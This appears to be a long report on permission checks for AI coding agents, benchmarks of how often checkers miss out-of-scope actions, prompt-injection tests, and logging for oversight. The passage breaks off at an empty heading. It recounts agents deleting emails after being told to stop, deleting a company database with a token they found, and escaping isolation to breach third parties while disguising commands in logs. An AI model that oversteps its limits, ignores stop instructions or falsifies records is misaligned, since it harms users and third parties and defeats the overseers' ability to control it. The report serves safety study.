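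Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand for work on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they involve more dangerous work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, although nothing in it indicates that auto mode makes things worse.

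Outside organizations ran two further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept back. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw the attacks Apollo had kept back, so the improvement can't come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

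Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference seems to come from the agents themselves. Without permission checks, the average success rate was 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Codex, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten new ones. By the 3/n rule, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work even though none of the 72 did.

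### What an inattentive reviewer is worth

In the earlier company example, a missed spam costs $10 and a review costs $2. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad messages saves at most $1.36 per review, even when the message is certain to be spam. This is less than the review costs, so accepting a message is always cheaper than reviewing it, and the review band disappears.

A dangerous command can do far more damage than a spam message, so even a poor reviewer may be worthwhile. Suppose a harmful command does $10,000 of damage, and glancing at a prompt takes ten cents' worth of a programmer's time. If people catch 13.6% of harmful commands, asking them is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about one in 13,600. But a person adds much less if the classifier has already approved the command. Of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, testers stopped only 6 that the classifier did not.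 At that rate, also asking a person about every command is worthwhile only if the chance of harm before either check is above about one in 570.

These thresholds would change if people reviewed requests more carefully. The testers did better early in a session. Users also reject far more plans than individual commands, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A person who receives three requests in 10,000 actions may read them more carefully than one who receives 720. Neither company's figures show whether fewer requests lead to more careful reading, because the testers' sessions contained many routine prompts.

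### When the request leaves the limits unstated

A clearly dangerous planted command tests whether a reviewer is paying attention, but many real mistakes are harder to recognize because the command would be fine if the user had meant something slightly different. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their 128 requests covered four kinds of operations work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request made the user's aim clear but did not specify exactly what the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable.

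The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the task allowed (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). This is higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because the two tests count different things. In the stress test, 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check, and any that exceeded the task counted as misses. The classifier examined the other 160 actions and missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the task.

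The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose, and they say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The 81% shows that the 17% doesn't apply to vague instructions about shared systems, but it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Of the actions it examined, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones and 29.7% of the forbidden ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

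*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for the same 128 tasks using newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checkers missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). The 93% doesn't describe Codex's default behaviour, because the researchers had set it to seek approval for changes inside the sandbox. By default, many such actions would run without review.

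Claude Code's 54% doesn't establish that it has improved since the first test, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72% and includes the earlier 70.3% for actions that the classifier examined. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 one time and 16 another.

Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that restriction. The agent proposes to delete somebody else's files, and the checker approves. When the restriction is added to the request, the checker blocks the same action.

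The researchers then added a statement of the permitted limits to every request and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Using a stronger model didn't reduce both. For Codex and Qwen Code, misses stayed about the same or rose slightly. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage checks and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False positives on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone would have made this failure look like a large improvement.

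Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In most of its explanations, it described the action as reversible or small. A user who says "only my files" presumably wants that limit to hold even when the damage is small.

Hiding tool output from the checker also matters more once the limits are clear. Yang and colleagues tested nine models under a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. With limits stated but no tool output, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Adding the output reduced this to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool output to protect the classifier from planted instructions, but this also leads to more mistakes about ownership. The study didn't test planted instructions in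 the checker's input, so it can't show whether the protection outweighs those mistakes.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, the limits were complete and correct because the researchers had derived them from the benchmark's answers, whereas users may forget a restriction or not know about it.

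*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a related benchmark covering 69 families of operations tasks, suggests that the problem extends beyond these 128 tasks. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, depending on the agent and model. The agents' actions were much worse when the target was less certain, but signs that an action could affect many systems made them only slightly less likely to act.

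These results give a reason for human approval that the 1,053-tester study couldn't measure. The user who wrote the request often knows whose files the agent may delete, while the checker has to infer it. But users can't apply this knowledge if they click through approval prompts without reading them. One question at the start, such as "Only your files?", may therefore be more useful than a request to approve each deletion. Yang and colleagues also suggest asking for clarification, but they didn't measure how many questions this would take.

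Auto mode treats a user's instruction, such as "don't push", as a reason to block the action, even if its default rules would allow it. But it doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens the conversation during a long session and removes the message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything the agent must never do.

### Approving less and interrupting more

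Programmers were already moving away from step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted Claude Code more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

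Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show that interruptions prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption also can't prevent harm from a command that has already run.

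A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. The agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode may weaken that safeguard because, according to the documentation, it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions.

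Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at the same time and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Zhou and Evan Magnussen, of Garner Health, have both narrowed the accept band for actions whose mistakes would affect somebody else. Zhou still reviews by hand when the agent comments on a colleague's code, and Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

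### The current default settings

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. A user's or employer's setting overrides this default, and organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law start in manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

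The newest versions are stricter about unattended runs. If nobody has chosen a mode, the run starts in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance. Operators can still select auto mode for these runs.

Codex still sends approval prompts to the user unless the user selects Auto-review, according to OpenAI's settings guide. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a programmer's blog post about that version, reports that an August release added a command-line option to turn on Auto-review for a session. In either setting, most of Codex's actions stay inside the sandbox and nobody reviews them, so the default affects only the remainder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so Claude Code users now have to remember to leave auto mode before starting that work.

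## AI agents that acted without anyone watching: three incidents

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had allowed them to do, and no automatic check stopped them in time. In February, an agent deleted a researcher's email as the researcher watched. In April, another deleted a company's main database and its backups. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began searching its logs for anything else its agents had done, and was still finding new cases two months later.

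### A mailbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on email. Yue told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but it deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's main inbox.

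Yue noticed because the agent posted its commands in their chat. One command, in a screenshot that Willison (2026) transcribed, was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Yue typed "Do not do that" and eventually "STOP OPENCLAW" (HackerNoon, *Your Agent Doesn't Need to Be Malicious to Ruin Your Day*), but the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

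Yue blamed context compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a session gets close to the limit, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary. If the limit is 200,000 words and emails average 300 words, a test inbox of 50 emails takes up only 15,000 words, and the software never needs to summarize. An inbox of 1,000 emails takes up 300,000 words, so the software has to summarize, starting with the oldest text, which includes Yue's seven-word condition. If the summary keeps the request to clean up the inbox but omits the condition, the model no longer has the instruction to wait.

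If Yue was right, the weeks of successful testing missed the fault, probably because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. But the screenshots don't prove that compaction was the cause. They show what the agent did and what Yue typed, but not the text the model received before each command, so the model could still have had the instruction and failed to follow it. The agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction, but a model may agree with a user's complaint whether or not it had the instruction when it acted.

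The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of them. As with quarantined email, this works only if somebody notices in time. If the agent had worked overnight and reported in the morning that the inbox was tidy, Yue might not have looked in the trash until a message was needed.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

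Yue's condition was part of the prompt, the text that the model works from. A rule there has an effect only if it is still in the context and the model follows it. Yue could instead have given the agent an access key that let it read mail but not delete or move it. The mail service would then have blocked every deletion, even if the model had lost the rule from its context. The stop messages had the same weakness as the rule because they were also text for the model to interpret. Shutting down the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model.

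*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in more general terms. Access controls in ordinary software set definite limits on what a program may do, while an agent gets much of its authority from natural language, which is ambiguous and depends on context.

Software rules are less flexible, however. A read-only key would also have prevented the agent from deleting the messages that Yue approved. Yue would have had to delete those by hand, or use a program that holds each deletion until the user confirms it. And no simple permission can express "delete the newsletters I've stopped reading". A few firm limits, especially on actions that are hard to undo, are therefore best enforced in software, with finer distinctions left to the prompt. Anthropic similarly advises writing a deny rule for anything Claude Code must never do.

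A software limit can also fail if the operator doesn't know how much it allows.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers depend on. The agent sent a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a public post the next day.

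The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a problem with its credentials. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched local files for another way in and found a token, which works like a password for programs. Railway accepted the token and deleted the storage volume without asking for confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* notes that PocketOS hadn't realized the token allowed this.

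The routine task presumably didn't require deleting anything, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions, but the token allowed them. Railway's software enforced the token's limits, but not those set by the task or the instructions.

The volume also held the recent backups, so the same request deleted them. A backup with another provider, under a key that the agent couldn't find, would have survived. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* that months of customer data were gone and that Crane blamed Railway's design as well as the agent.

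That turned out to be too pessimistic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the data were eventually recovered, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and some rental companies effectively had to stop work. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post. The post drew 4.5 million views. If this account is right, PocketOS recovered its data with the provider's help rather than from a backup it controlled, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

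Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect, similar to the quarantine where mail filters hold blocked messages. Suppose that keeping a deleted volume for a few days costs $1 and losing a live database costs $100,000. The delay is then worthwhile if more than one deletion in 100,000 is a mistake.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated its rules. The Verge advises caution about such details because some of them come from the chatbot itself. A model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the session and may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the deletion. The agent's commands and Railway's record of the request are better evidence. They can establish which token the agent used and what it deleted, but they can't directly show why the model chose to delete the volume.

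### OpenAI searches its own logs

OpenAI's agents were in restricted research environments, and the company meant to keep the agents in the July test isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them.

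Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected, contained and disclosed it before OpenAI established that its own models were responsible, as OpenAI acknowledged in July. The AI Incident Database dates Hugging Face's disclosure to July 16 and OpenAI's attribution to July 21.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert brought the activity to on-call staff, as a review band is supposed to do, and they decided that they didn't need to stop the test. About a month before that, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission.

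Other discoveries came later still:

| What the agents did | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an improvised message board | By late May | Late May, then the June 27 alert | By August 26 |
| Broke into an Australian government health data portal | June | August | September 10 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July | By July 21 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
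| Posted 53 ChatGPT users' images | Not disclosed | By September 25 | September 25 |

The details about Australia come from its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. OpenAI sent its notice to a general government inbox, and Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable. The delay can also mean that evidence is deleted before the notice arrives. An organization that keeps its logs for 90 days and received such a notice on September 10 would already have lost its logs from before June 12.

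Reuters also reported that one person briefed on the matter estimated OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number kept rising as staff went through more logs. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident and expected the review to take months. The count therefore depends partly on how much of the logs OpenAI had examined, and a higher number later wouldn't mean that its agents had become worse. The Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to check their own agents, and they found similar behavior.

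The incidents a company finds also depend on what it looks for. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A search for security breaches could easily miss an agent that uses a public website normally but posts something there that it shouldn't.

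In one such case, agents sent the 53 images to image-hosting sites, under links that weren't publicly listed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the images came from people who hadn't opted out of having their ChatGPT data used for training. By September 25 the hosting providers had removed most but not all of them. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when its agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people.

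Removing an image doesn't reveal who had already opened the link. OpenAI may also be unable to work out whom to warn that their image was exposed, because it strips names, contact details and metadata from user data before training. This protects users' privacy by making the data hard to trace, but the picture itself may still identify someone.

The owners of some affected websites may not hear anything either. OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations by late September, starting with cases in which its agents may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise done harm. Mills quotes the company as saying it notifies organizations about verified cases that "meet our disclosure criteria". OpenAI therefore has to set another threshold, for which incidents to report, and a website owner whose incident falls below it has no way to object.

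### What outside investigators could not establish

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Their access was unusually good for outsiders but still left large gaps.

The first gap was in what METR covered. It concentrated on July 7 to 13, within dates that OpenAI had set. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI conducted its investigation. METR also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't check that report's claims. METR's findings therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should have discovered the problem sooner.

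The investigators also lacked a complete record of the week they studied. After they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. Their analysis covers only agents that used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. They therefore learned a lot about how the attackers cooperated but very little about what the other agents were doing.

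The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because the agents under investigation had found ways to disguise which command they had run. METR saw only small falsifications, but more successful ones would have been harder to find, so investigators can't fully trust a log that the agent was able to alter.

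OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and this admission makes the report more credible, but an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't face the same pressure.

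In November, OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This should help staff discover an agent's actions sooner. But an existing OpenAI tool had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, so any improvement will depend on how staff respond to alerts.

### How often agents overstep

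Three incidents can show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Suppose people give agents a million mailbox tasks in a month and one mass deletion makes the news. If every victim goes public, the rate is one in a million. If only one victim in 100 does, the rate is one in 10,000, but the news looks the same. These three incidents were also unusually likely to become public. Yue works on AI safety at a well-known company, PocketOS's customers couldn't work without its database, and Hugging Face was able to detect an intruder.

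*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of agent failures into categories. Of these reports, 498, or 7.5%, concerned agents that exceeded the scope of their task. Another 276 concerned agents that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 concerned agents that asked when they didn't need to. The 7.5% is a share of reported failures, not of all the tasks that agents carried out. Users may also be much more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the reports don't establish that failing to ask is more common than asking unnecessarily.

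Researchers who run the tasks themselves know how many were run, so they can calculate how often agents exceed their authority. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases of agents doing so and turned each into a task. They then produced 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

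For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions went beyond the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult an online forum. In the run the study describes, the agent reports the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The test environment didn't block such actions, but there was always a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

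The researchers ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Another model judged whether the agent had overstepped in each run, and a person who checked 100 of these verdicts agreed with 97.

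| Condition | Runs with overstepping | Alternative | Runs with overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Planted malicious instructions | 17.6% |
| Overstepping does direct harm | 17.9% | No direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

Ordinary pressures included an urgent item next to the assigned one, a shortcut that was easier than the permitted route, and so much material that an early restriction got lost, much as Yue suspected. In matched tasks, these pressures led to more overstepping than planted instructions did, so defenses against attackers would not prevent many of these failures. The agents weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. The difference was about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

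Checking the finished work wouldn't have helped users much either. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. A user who received the right answer to the compilation problem would have no reason to suspect that the code was now on a forum.

Asking the user seems useful, but the study doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate. The agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and had been told to refuse anything out of bounds, whereas the real Claude Code users described earlier approved nearly every request.

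Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That estimate holds only for tasks like theirs, which were all derived from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. Of the 286 tasks, 118 contain malicious instructions, which most everyday tasks don't, and the environment left out access controls that might have blocked some of the actions. The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably lower. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which used deliberately underspecified operations tasks, found that more than half of runs crossed a boundary, so the choice of tasks can change the result severalfold.

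Some features of the study could make its rate too low instead. It counted only forbidden actions the researchers had listed in advance, so an agent could overstep in another way without affecting the figure. Runs lasted at most about five minutes and 35 turns, too short for many of the problems that arise when an agent works for hours. The 6,864 runs are variations on 44 cases, all from public sources in English, so they cover far fewer kinds of situation than the total suggests.

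To learn how often its own agents exceed what users have allowed, a company would have to draw a random sample of the agents' runs and compare each agent's actions with the user's instructions. It could use the 3/n rule to choose the sample size. The checkers would need the instructions as well as the actions, because they couldn't tell from a record of 200 deleted emails whether the user had asked the agent to wait.

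## What AI agents record and what the law requires them to keep

To find out whether an agent overstepped, a company needs a record of what the agent did and what people had told it to do. Claude Code and Codex can produce such a record, but they send it to the company's own systems only if someone turns this on. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for many high-risk AI systems, though most of the filters and agents described so far probably won't count as high-risk.

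### The record of one archived email

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive old newsletters, and during the night it also archives a job offer. Three weeks later the user learns that the offer existed. An investigator would need the following:

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in force | "Archive newsletters older than a week" | Whether the action went beyond the request |
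| Action and target | Moved message 18c4 out of the inbox at 2:14 a.m. | Which message to look for |
| Approval and reason | A rule allows all archiving, so nobody was asked | Which rule or reviewer to correct |
| Versions | The model, the agent software and the rules in use that night | Whether the fault still exists |
| Result | The mail service confirmed the move | Whether the action took effect |
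| Way to undo it | The message had been in the inbox, unread | How to restore it exactly |

To show which instruction was in force, the record needs to include the text that the model received just before it acted. This may differ from the user's original message because the agent's software may summarize that message during a long session, as Yue suspected in the mailbox case.

Before an action runs, the software also has to save the information needed to undo it. Once a message has been marked as read, for example, there may be no record that it was unread. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

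### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

An agent often finishes by reporting what it did, such as archiving 214 newsletters. The model writes this report using the same judgment it used for the task, so if it misclassified a job offer as a newsletter, it will probably count the offer among the 214. A log made by the surrounding software would list the offer by its message ID, such as 18c4, however the model classified it.

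Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's checking model for a similar reason. An investigator can still use these explanations, but has to check them against the log.

OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a file changing, so the security team has to work out why. Its security team therefore also uses Codex's logs, which include the user's request and the approval decisions. These logs are made at the time of the action, unlike the PocketOS agent's later explanation.

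### What Claude Code records

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer and by default deletes it after 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. With that setting, a user who discovers a mistake five weeks after a session can't consult the transcript.

An administrator who wants a central record has to turn on event export and choose a destination. Claude Code then sends an event for each decision to allow or refuse an action. By default, the events leave out the text of the user's prompt, the commands and the file paths. If the user has connected Claude Code to a mail service, the log replaces the name of the mail tool with a generic label. In the example, the log would show only that an agent successfully used some external tool at 2:14 a.m.

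The administrator can add these details, but for most tools Claude Code cuts any single value to 512 characters. If an agent archived 200 emails in one request and listed them in a single value, at 17 characters each, the log would include only about the first 30.

The log also records little about why an action was allowed. It distinguishes decisions by the user from automatic ones, but it gives the same label, "config", to actions allowed by a user's rule, by the employer's policy, by the permission mode or because the tool is considered safe. Auto mode is a permission mode, so approvals by its checking model presumably get this label too. Most of those approvals are one-word verdicts that include no reason the log could record.

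A company can fill some of these gaps with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before an action. The hook receives the same identifier that appears in the log, so it could save the version of the company's rules and the email's previous folder under that identifier.

Another setting saves the requests that Claude Code sends to the model. These contain the conversation as the model receives it, so they would show whether an instruction was still present after the conversation was summarized. Such a log could have established what went wrong in Yue's inbox. In the event stream, Claude Code cuts each request to 60 KB by default, or roughly 10,000 words, which is too little for a long session, but it can save complete requests as files instead. It removes the model's extended reasoning in both cases.

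### Records from Claude's desktop agent

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can also export events. It exports no data until an administrator enters a destination, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The events show whether the user approved or rejected an action, or whether it ran automatically under existing permissions.

Current versions of the desktop app leave out the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the administrator asks for it. The export never includes this text for scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. If a nightly cloud task tidied an inbox, the exported events would not show which emails it moved, even though nobody is likely to be watching it.

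Large customers can retrieve fuller transcripts from Anthropic's servers through its Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these transcripts contain prompts, responses and tool activity. Coverage of Cowork and Claude Code is still in beta, and it leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

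Anthropic warns administrators to set up these records before giving staff access. The Compliance API captures transcripts of sessions on staff computers only while it is enabled, so a company that enables it after an incident can't recover the transcript.

### Codex and Microsoft's Copilot

Codex's event export is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. When someone turns it on, the events include approved and denied actions, how long each action took, whether it succeeded and a snippet of its output. They omit the text of prompts unless the user or administrator chooses to include it. OpenAI describes the source of each decision as either the configuration or the user, so it is unclear how the export records an approval by Auto-review.

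Enterprise customers can also download compliance logs from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Governance* says these contain the prompts and Codex's responses, and that OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. A customer who needs the logs for longer has to download them regularly, because OpenAI can't recover them after deletion.

The compliance logs cover people who sign in through ChatGPT, but not those who use an API key, a code that gives a program direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so the logs record their activity.

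By contrast, as of 2025, Microsoft's Purview audit service automatically recorded interactions with the Copilot assistant and kept the records for 180 days under a standard license. The records listed the files Copilot had used but not the text of the conversation, which administrators had to look up with other tools.

| Record | On by default? | How long is it kept? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
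| Claude Code transcript | Yes | 30 days | It is on the user's computer |
| Claude Code events | No | The customer decides | No prompts or commands by default |
| Cowork events | No | The customer decides | No content from scheduled cloud tasks |
| Codex events | No | The customer decides | No prompts by default |
| OpenAI compliance logs | For enterprise customers | Up to 30 days | No sessions that use an API key |
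| Microsoft audit records (2025) | Yes | 180 days | No text of the conversation |

### OpenTelemetry

Claude Code, Cowork and Codex export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records from a program to a monitoring system. OpenTelemetry has three kinds of record, which Anthropic calls metrics, log events and traces. When an agent archives an email, a metric adds one to a count of actions, and a log event stores the time, the tool and the result. A trace links the user's request to the model's response and the action that followed, and records how long each step took.

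OpenTelemetry also has standard names for the parts of an AI agent's work, such as running an agent, calling a model and using a tool, so that records from different products can be compared. In 2025 these conventions were still in development, and recording the text of messages and tool inputs was optional.

Agents that use the same format can still record different details. Claude Code calls its approval event `claude_code.tool_decision` and gives six possible sources for the decision, while Codex calls its event `codex.tool_decision` and, according to OpenAI's description, distinguishes only two. A company that uses both can collect the events in one place, but it has to translate between the two schemes before it can compare how often people approved actions.

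### Private information in logs

Companies have good reason to leave content out of logs, because a prompt may contain a patient's diagnosis and a command may contain a password. A full log also lets an employer read everything its staff have asked an agent to do. But without the content, an investigator may not be able to tell which email the agent archived.

One compromise is to record an email's identifier instead of its content. An investigator with access to the mailbox can look up message 18c4, but someone who can read only the log can't see what it said. This doesn't work if the agent has permanently deleted the email, so a company might save a protected copy before the agent does anything irreversible. It could store these copies separately from the log, let fewer people read them and delete them sooner.

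A log can still identify people when it leaves out the content. Cowork's events always include users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, and a folder name like "Divorce" reveals personal information even if nobody opens the folder. Anthropic advises administrators to filter such data as they collect it.

### Too many actions to read

Suppose a company has 500 programmers, each with an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. At 2 KB per action, the log grows by 1 GB a day, so six months of it would fit on a laptop. But a person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 1,400 hours to read one day's log.

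Software therefore has to do most of the searching. OpenAI uses an AI agent to investigate when its security software reports that Codex has done something unusual. The agent examines the user's request, the approvals and the results, and passes its analysis to the security team. People don't have to read every log, but the agent investigates only after an alert, so it won't find a harmful action that looked normal.

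A company can look for some of those actions directly. Claude Code logs each change of permission mode, for example, so an administrator could search for sessions where someone relaxed the checks shortly before a deletion. To find mistakes that nobody has thought to search for, the company needs a random sample of actions, as in the bank audits. The sample should include some cases that the investigating agent dismissed, because METR found such agents unreliable when it used them to read OpenAI's transcripts.

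Claude Code supplies only the events, and Anthropic leaves customers to detect anything unusual in them. Detection is easier if staff use agents in similar ways. Vorwerck quotes Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, who says it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without such monitoring.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

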